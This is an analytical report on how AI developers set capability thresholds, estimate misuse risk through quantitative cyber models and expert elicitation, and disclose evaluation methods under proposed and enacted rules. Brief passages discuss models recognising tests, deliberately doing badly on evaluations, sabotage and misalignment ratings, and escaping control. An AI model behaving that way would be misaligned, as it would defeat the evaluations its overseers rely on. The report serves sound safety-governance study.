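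The policy sets a lower standard of proof for the cause of a doubling than for the doubling itself. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, but automated research need only "plausibly" account for much of it, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had argued that it could confidently attribute its gains to people. If the private August estimate of just under two is the right figure to compare with the threshold, Anthropic's best guess was below the threshold, but an upper bound might have been above it, as in the example of the 50 attempts.

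Version 3.3 took effect seven weeks after the Mythos Preview card and also reworded the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, as Anthropic had said it probably would. In the July text, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

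The revision raises the amount of help a model must give, which matches how Anthropic had already interpreted the old wording, but it also lowers the amount of harm required. The threshold now covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, whereas the old one covered weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Whether the new threshold is higher or lower overall depends on which condition a particular model would fail.

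### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The February rewrite changed both the definition of a threshold crossing and its consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised since the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

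Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of its commitments apply only if competitors do the same.

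Anthropic also gives a technical reason, saying that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument instead of a particular test result. This is realistic, given how quickly its tests became obsolete, but it lets the developer choose the test as well as interpret the score. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

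Companies may also be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the answer has weaker consequences. A company that will apply the same safeguards either way gains little by arguing that the model has not crossed it. Anthropic says it may examine a threshold in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place, as it did for known biological weapons.

### Declaring a threshold crossed as a precaution

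OpenAI, by contrast, has sometimes assumed the higher level of capability when in doubt. Its Preparedness Framework distinguishes High and Critical levels. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a launch in that field. Under this approach, the developer applies the safeguards for the higher level while its evidence is incomplete, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe.

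Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a more restricted version two days later.

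These decisions suggest that developers do not always choose the assumption that makes a model look safest. But OpenAI's caution here is limited evidence of how it would treat risks that take years to appear, because a high rating can also advertise a model's power, and a company that understates a hacking capability may soon be found out.

Ratings from different companies aren't directly comparable either. In February, Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so Opus 4.6 could not cross one even though it had saturated the company's cyber tests.

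### How precise the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the commitments in 12 AI companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

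Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

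Setting thresholds is part of risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best practices combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which let a company keep its commitment whatever it decides. It was also often unclear who would make the final decision.

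The scores depend on the researchers' own choices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were good. They also note that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They took their standard from an earlier framework whose lead author, Campos, also worked on this study. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and that vague language can be a practical response to technical uncertainty. Anthropic's score of 34% applies to a policy that the company has since replaced, in February.

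Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a sensible correction unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a log, so its revisions are easier to examine than most.

Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. Suppose one company releases a model that raises the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 2%. A second company then releases an equally capable model, which raises the chance only to 2.1%. The second company can truthfully report that it added very little risk, and so can every company after it. If each new release also becomes the baseline for the next, small increases can add up to a large one that no company has to count as its own. Stelling and colleagues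 warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way.

Comparing a model with competitors' models is still informative, because withholding it achieves little if an equivalent is freely available. A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's from 2023, avoids the gradual drift. Under its policy, Anthropic considers competitors' behaviour later, when deciding which safeguards it can commit to on its own.

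## From test scores to a probability of harm

Capability thresholds concern what an AI model can do. The chance that the model causes harm also depends on who uses it, what they want and who tries to stop them, which a developer can't learn by testing the model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore describe capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself.

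Suppose tests show that an AI model can write working malware. Before its developer can put a yearly probability on serious damage, it has to make assumptions about:

- the threat scenarios, meaning which attacks could use this ability and against whom
- how many people would try, how skilled they are and how often they would try
- the uplift, meaning how much the AI model adds to what they could do without it
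- their chance of success at every other step of the attack
- how many of them the developer's safeguards would stop
- how much damage a successful attack would do

A developer can change any of these assumptions, and so the final probability, without running another test.

### How a risk model works

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored companies' safety frameworks, led the work. For each scenario, the researchers calculated:

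expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $30 million a year.

An attack usually takes several steps, which together form an event chain. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining first access to a network or stealing passwords. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the chance of success is a product:

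P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

They first used crime statistics and case studies to build baselines in which AI gives attackers no useful help, and had a cybersecurity expert review each one. Good data are scarce even for these baselines. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and sources can give widely different values for the same statistic.

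To estimate uplift, the researchers linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the researchers had to assume that skill at technical tasks is some indication of skill at social engineering.

The researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers, because no formula converts a benchmark score into a chance of breaking into a company. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again on their own. The ransomware scenario for small companies had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates.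 The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

A computer then combines the answers by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

### What the experts estimated

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, shows the elicitation step in more detail. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about one step of an attack on a large American company. In the scenario, a criminal group has already got in through targeted phishing emails and must now create and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

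The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve. Total risk is a product, so changing the estimate for this one step changes the total in proportion if the other factors stay the same.

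| AI available to the group | Chance that the malware step succeeds | Total risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 |
| AI models of the time | 30–35% | 1.2–1.4 times |
| An AI model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% | 1.6–2.6 times |

The last row was hypothetical when the experts considered it, but it is probably the more relevant one now, because Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's own cyber tests in February 2026.

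These figures come from very few people. The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question, and excluded two of those seven for misreading what was asked. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help criminals a great deal, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought the same model would help only a little, because real malware development is messier than the puzzles. Both views are defensible, so a developer that assembled its own panel could change the result through its choice of experts.

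The wording of the question also affected the estimates. Experts asked whether it meant that the AI model could solve a task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several, and some answered under different assumptions. For the easiest task, one expert first estimated a 75% chance of success, then lowered it to 30% after the discussion.

In the larger study, nine experts estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies. Because human panels are slow, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the factors are combined. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about an eleventh as large, and the human and AI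 estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only the AI's estimates, after an expert had checked them for implausible values. They warn that the results may be systematically too low. A developer that automated its risk estimates this way would save a lot of time, but it might also get a lower figure, possibly by using its own AI product to make the estimates.

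In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, damage fell. The AI estimator's explanation was that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities, they fitted a distribution with this mean:

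mean = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million, with limits of $1 million and $30 million, which gives a mean of $6.5 million. With AI, the estimator raises the most likely value to $3 million but narrows the limits to $2 million and $5 million, so the mean falls by about half, to $3.2 million. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, so AI could appear to reduce harm because the estimator's ranges were too narrow.

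The estimate also depends on which summary statistic a developer reports. In the human estimates of ransomware risk, a few very high values pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. A developer that reported the median would therefore publish a much lower figure from the same simulation. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of their exact numbers at this stage.

### Small differences multiplied

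In a long chain of events, modest disagreements about the probability of each step become large disagreements about the probability of the whole chain. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If the chance at each step is 0.3, the total is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, which is about 13 times lower.

A gap between 0.3 and 0.5 is well within the range of expert disagreement. The pilot's estimate of 40–65% for a single step spans almost the same ratio, and using the top of that range instead of the bottom for all five steps would raise the result 11-fold. Even lowering each step from 0.5 to 0.45 cuts the result by 41%, and a reviewer would struggle to object to any one of those changes.

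The number of attempts matters just as much. The table uses the formula for repeated attempts and assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Chance at each of five steps | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 10 succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 27% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 2.4% | 22% |

Steps are rarely independent, because an attacker who is good at one is usually good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and the rest are beginners who succeed with probability 0.1. The average at every step is 0.5, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 3.1%. But the experts complete all five steps 59% of the time and the beginners almost never do, so the overall probability of success is about 30%.

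Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. The risk models for cyberattacks partly deal with them, because experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. In the example, the correct probabilities would be 0.5 for the first step, 0.82 for the second and about 0.9 for the rest. The method works only if the experts adjust their answers that much.

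The number of attackers can also depend on their chance of success. If AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits attract 50% more attackers, the risk triples. Companies might respond by spending more on security, which would lower the risk. Murray and colleagues held defences constant, so their results include neither reaction.

Leaving out a scenario can only make the total lower. Suppose a developer models two routes to a disaster, each with a 0.1% chance per year, and overlooks a third with a 1% chance. It reports 0.2% when the total is about 1.2%. The developer could vary every number in the two modelled routes and never discover the third. Some omission is unavoidable, and Murray and colleagues kept their list to nine scenarios partly by favouring attacks that have been common in the past. That is sensible for ransomware, but it would exclude most of the catastrophes AI developers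 worry about, because those have never happened. They also counted only economic damage, although an attack on a power grid or a water supply could kill people.

The estimate also depends on how many attackers the safeguards are assumed to stop. In the cyber risk models, attackers have full use of the AI, either because they got past its safeguards or because they altered a model with public weights. A developer estimating the risk of its own product would count only the attackers who get past its filters. If it assumes that the filters stop 99% of attackers instead of 90%, its estimate of the risk added by the AI falls tenfold. This percentage can be badly wrong without the developer knowing, as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers showed.

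### What a rating of "very low" means

Anthropic gives its overall conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining this rating with another qualitative phrase, that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions.

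Anthropic again used "very low but not negligible" to describe the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and, in April, the risk from known biological and chemical weapons. The ratings cover different dangers and increasingly capable AI models. The sabotage risk could have grown tenfold between the pilot and Opus 4.6, say from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the phrase would still have been accurate.

Readers can hold a developer to a risk rating only if they know how large a harm it covers, over what period, and what range of probabilities the words stand for. Without the range, someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 can both accept "very low". Agreement on a rating can also hide disagreement about the reasoning behind it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

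Developers who express likelihoods in words still have to combine them, as they would numerical probabilities. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It supports this with four narrower claims: that such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately harmful training, "somewhat unlikely" given how the company trained the current models, and "unlikely" given its alignment tests.

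Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply (0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25), which gives a probability of about 1.8%. If they all depend on the same observations of how models behave when watched, they amount to one argument, and the probability is nearer 20%. "Very unlikely" fits the lower figure much better. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the four claims at once.

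The August ratings also show how hard it can be to trace a change in rating to a change in input. The link is clearest for the revised rating on known biological and chemical weapons, which followed the discovery that classifiers had been off. Even there, the wording doesn't show how much the gap added to the risk.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the company raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. This was the more cautious choice, but it meant a reader could not work out the rating from the argument.

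According to the blog analysis, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with less conviction because the best tests had saturated. METR, however, described the February rating as "very low" and did not think the report adequately supported it. From these accounts, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic raised the rating in the August report.

### The case for and against numbers

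American nuclear regulators faced a similar choice in the 1960s. They had argued that even the worst reactor accident would not harm the public, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then needed probabilities, because they had to argue that such accidents were possible but unlikely enough.

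In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. The study traced sequences of failures that could release radiation and estimated how likely each one was. One technical adviser had questioned whether anyone should attempt this before they knew how. Critics argued that the study understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected its findings.

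Although WASH-1400's overall figure was disputed, the study helped show where the risk lay. It found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, not from the spectacular failures that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with faults of that kind. Because the study set out its assumptions, later analysts could correct them one at a time, and probabilistic assessment became a foundation of nuclear regulation.

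Supporters of quantitative modelling expect the same benefit for AI. The malware pilot revealed a specific disagreement that researchers could investigate, over whether puzzle scores predict ability in real criminal work. An argument over whether a risk is "low" or "very low" gives them much less to investigate. Numbers also make inconsistencies visible. A developer that reports twice as many capable attackers but the same total risk has to say which other factor fell.

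The comparison with reactors is limited because engineers can record how often a reactor's parts fail, while AI developers have few past incidents to count. With so little data, a figure as precise as 0.24% may be only an opinion, and a more elaborate simulation makes it harder for outsiders to see that the inputs were guesses.

One argument for asking experts to estimate the total harm directly is that they could allow for things the risk model leaves out, such as better defences, new kinds of attack or government intervention. Another is that if experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, multiplying their answers in a structure the organisers chose hides that disagreement. Supporters of the step-by-step method reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each imagine a different attack. Nobody has yet checked the nine cyber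 risk models against records of real incidents, which would be one way to test the method.

Developers can report a range of probabilities instead of a bare adjective or a single decimal. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of standard categories for likelihood and impact. A developer could similarly define "very low" as a range of yearly probabilities for a stated harm. It could also publish the range for each step. If five steps each have a 0.3 to 0.5 chance of success, readers can calculate that the overall probability is between 0.24% and 3.1%, and ask the developer to explain a figure near either end.

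## Rules on what developers must disclose

Readers can question a developer's assumptions only if they know what they are. Researchers have proposed detailed rules on what developers should disclose about their tests. California, New York and the European Union have also adopted disclosure rules, but the two American laws require summaries of results and barely address methods.

### Stating and defending assumptions

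Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, made the strictest of these proposals. They want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. When a developer argues that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities, the argument depends on three assumptions:

- The developer has considered every way the model could cause harm.
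- A model that fails the test would also fail at the real task.
- The testers brought out the model's full capability.

A test can be a poor stand-in for the real task if there is another route to the same harm. A model that fails at writing malware, for example, might still get into a company's network by talking an employee into revealing a password.

Developers also use tests of current models to judge whether the next one will be safe to train. They look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Three are versions of those above, and the other four are:

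- Models always gain the precursor before the dangerous capability.
- The gap between the two is large enough, and testing frequent enough, to give a warning in time.
- The developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
- The developer's forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the assumptions about an existing model when the concern is misuse by people. The developer would need to understand the threats as well as the attackers do, and to give its testers more freedom with the model than the public gets. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it might find routes that no person would think of or deliberately do badly on the test. They also think nobody can currently show that the gap between precursor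 and dangerous capabilities is wide enough. Anthropic admitted much the same about its own safety buffers in 2024.

Regulators could halt development if a developer did not list its assumptions or if reviewers found its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to believe that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Developers should still run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, because the results are informative, but they should not cite those tests as proof of safety.

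Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so their disclosure rule would probably work as a moratorium on the most capable models. People who think the danger is severe may see that as an advantage, but it makes the proposal much harder for a government to adopt than a rule that only requires developers to provide information. The proposal also gives no number for "very high probability", so reviewers would have to decide what it means.

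The listed assumptions are also broad, so a developer could defend its elicitation as adequate without saying exactly which tools it used. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, but it leaves out discarded runs and the choice of curve.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what a developer's model report, such as a system card, should contain about each benchmark for chemical or biological weapons risk. It was revised after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

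STREAM has 28 criteria. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and giving further details earns the full point. Some criteria are alternatives, and which one applies depends, for example, on whether people or an AI model grade the answers. The table combines these.

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | The capability it measures and the threat it concerns | Why it suits that threat, and its main limitations |
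| Meaning of a score | Whether a score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show this, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Example | One question with a sample answer | Whether it is typical of the test |
| Number of questions | How many the model attempted | How the developer chose them, if it used only part of a test |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, short answer or a longer task | Unusual scoring rules and changes to the designer's method |
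| Answer key | Who wrote it, and their qualifications | Quality checks |
| Graders | Their qualifications, or the AI model used | How many there were and how the developer recruited them, or any changes to the AI model |
| Grading process | The instructions, and whether human graders knew whose answers they were marking | How the developer combined grades, and an example prompt for an AI grader |
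| Reliability of grading | Whether human graders agreed, or whether anyone checked the AI grader | A statistic for the level of agreement |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and with which safeguards | How their capability differs from that of the released model |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, or why they did not |
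| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffold and sampling method | Full details, including limits on time and tokens |
| Results | The most suitable statistics, usually the mean and the maximum | Why the developer chose them |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Figures for each condition, or a reason for not testing any |
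| Human comparison | How many people took the test and their qualifications, or why nobody did | How the developer recruited them, or details supporting its reason |
| Human results | Their scores, or another point of comparison | Uncertainty and differences from the AI test, or the weaknesses of the other comparison |
| Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and the time people actually took |
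| Conclusion | The model's risk level and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much each test and other evidence contributed |
| Contrary evidence | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |
| Forecast | How performance might improve over the next three to six months | Reasons, and when a later model might reach a threshold |
| Time for review | Some indication of how long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure |

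The remaining criterion is that a report should state whether staff doubted or disputed the results in notable ways that could have affected the conclusion.

Several of these items cover choices that changed results in earlier examples. Under STREAM, Anthropic would have given an interval for the first virology task and explained why it reported the best score, so readers could have judged whether Mythos Preview really did better than Opus 4.6. The item on other test conditions includes results with and without safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues had also asked for.

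STREAM would not reveal every choice. To earn full credit on uncertainty, a developer must give the number of runs included in its statistics. If it ran a test 30 times and discarded six runs, it could correctly report 24. The standard also lets developers choose which statistic to report, and it doesn't cover human trials, such as the one in which biologists wrote virus protocols. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they are judging the reporting and not the tests, so a bad test could get a full score if the developer described it well.

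Publishing so much detail about weapons tests could help people who want to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers black out parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. Developers can withhold other sensitive details without losing credit if they give the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. This protects dangerous information well, but everyone else has to trust that the independent body reviewed the information carefully.

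They also tried to limit the work involved by supplying a three-page template, and found that a few sentences are often enough for one criterion. But all the information has to be in the report itself, even if somebody has already published it elsewhere. That makes the report longer but saves readers from searching several papers to find out how a score came about.

McCaslin and colleagues argue for strict reporting by citing companies that misled the public about safety, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Reporting standards are a weak defence against such fraud, because a company willing to falsify a test can also fill in a template with false data. The standards should work better against selective reporting, where the published numbers are true but incomplete.

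### How real reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted each set of alternative criteria as one, which left 23 criteria, not all of which applied to every test.

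OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies did better as a group. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report earned full credit.

Many of the gaps would therefore be easy to close. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while the other two gave human scores without confidence intervals.

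No report met any of the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or specific results that would have changed its conclusion. The last two matter most for detecting a convenient assumption, because they show how hard the developer looked for a capability and what it would have accepted as proof of danger. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out elicitation details to avoid helping attackers or competitors. They recommend that companies state in advance which results would worry them, in an indicative list they could still revise.

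The virology test also shows how the format of a question can hide progress. OpenAI asked its models to pick the single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling.

OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out, so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose a convenient format. But even readers who knew the format could not have told from the report that o3 was better at the task, because finding that out required running the other version.

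Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published studies. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which looks much more alarming than a modest gain over its predecessor. However, one of the human scores came from a harder version of the virology test, which makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should.

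All three researchers who scored the reports had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had published the reports before the standard existed. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies for comment and accepted that others might score some items differently. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies would probably have scored lower. They also had the impression that reporting was improving.

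### Reports on internal use

Developers usually write a model report when they release a model, but their own staff may have been using it for months by then. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) proposes what developers should tell regulators about models they use internally. Its reporting format is designed to fit the rules of California, New York and the EU, but it covers more than those rules require.

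Under this proposal, a developer would argue that internal use of the model is acceptably safe. It would consider two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals it. For each, it would assess the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If a new model undermined the previous argument, the developer would submit a new argument within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months.

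Several of the proposed standards apply directly to a developer's choice of methods:

- A technical annex gives the prompts, scaffolding and scoring criteria for every evaluation.
- The report presents the strongest counterarguments to the developer's own conclusion.
- The developer states its uncertainty and, where possible, gives bounds.
- If the developer leaves out a recommended type of evidence, it explains why.

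The rule on omissions exists because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a developer left something out deliberately or overlooked it. When METR assessed GPT-5, for example, it reported that it had skipped certain sabotage tests because the model's abilities were too limited for them to be necessary.

Delaney and colleagues also list evidence that would help outsiders judge how much AI is speeding up a company's research, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and how well people and AI do on matched research tasks, separately and together. A company that surveys its staff should take care over how it words the questions, whom it asks, what kind of speed-up it asks them to estimate and how long they take to answer. If Anthropic had reported on its surveys in this way, readers would have learned more about how it chose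 respondents.

A company asked to argue against its own risk estimate can choose a counterargument it knows how to answer. But once the counterargument is published, critics can check it. If METR or a former employee knows of a stronger one, they can point to a specific omission that the company has to explain.

The proposal's safety standard also involves a choice of baseline. A developer need only argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with AI systems and other tools already available to the public. As public models become more capable, the same internal model will look less risky by this standard, even if the absolute danger has grown.

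These disclosure requirements could make reports too long for most people to read. System cards are already long, and a full technical annex would add many more pages. Delaney and colleagues would make the length depend on how much the risk has changed, and would let developers refer to recent evaluations instead of repeating them. Length is less of a problem in the annex, because its main users would be specialists checking a particular number. It does more harm in the public summary, where readers can easily miss a decisive assumption among many pages.

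Delaney and colleagues would let companies remove intellectual property and dangerous details from public summaries, but want regulators to receive the most complete version possible. Information on defences against insiders would go in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its reporting duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,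 certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card.

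The law sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries. It encourages developers to follow industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it. A company therefore doesn't have to state which scaffold it used, how many attempts it allowed or which curve it fitted.

Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

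SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The prohibition doesn't apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that calculated a risk under several defensible sets of assumptions and published only the lowest figure might have misled its readers, but it could reply that each assumption was reasonable. To show bad faith, the state would probably need internal documents or testimony about why the company chose that figure.

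The law forbids a company to punish employees who assess or manage the most serious risks for telling the attorney general about a violation, if they have reasonable cause to believe there was one. Their testimony, which this protection makes possible, may do more than the published summaries to expose a convenient assumption, because they are likely to know which other assumptions the company tried.

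Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. These duties apply only to information removed from a document, so they don't cover an unfavourable calculation that a company never included.

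Disclosure can expose trade secrets. Details of elicitation can show competitors how to get more out of their own models, and evidence on AI-driven research may reveal what a company is working on. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's assessment on such grounds. But some modelling assumptions reveal little that competitors could use. Knowing the elasticity Anthropic used to convert productivity into progress probably wouldn't help a rival build a better model, although that number might determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

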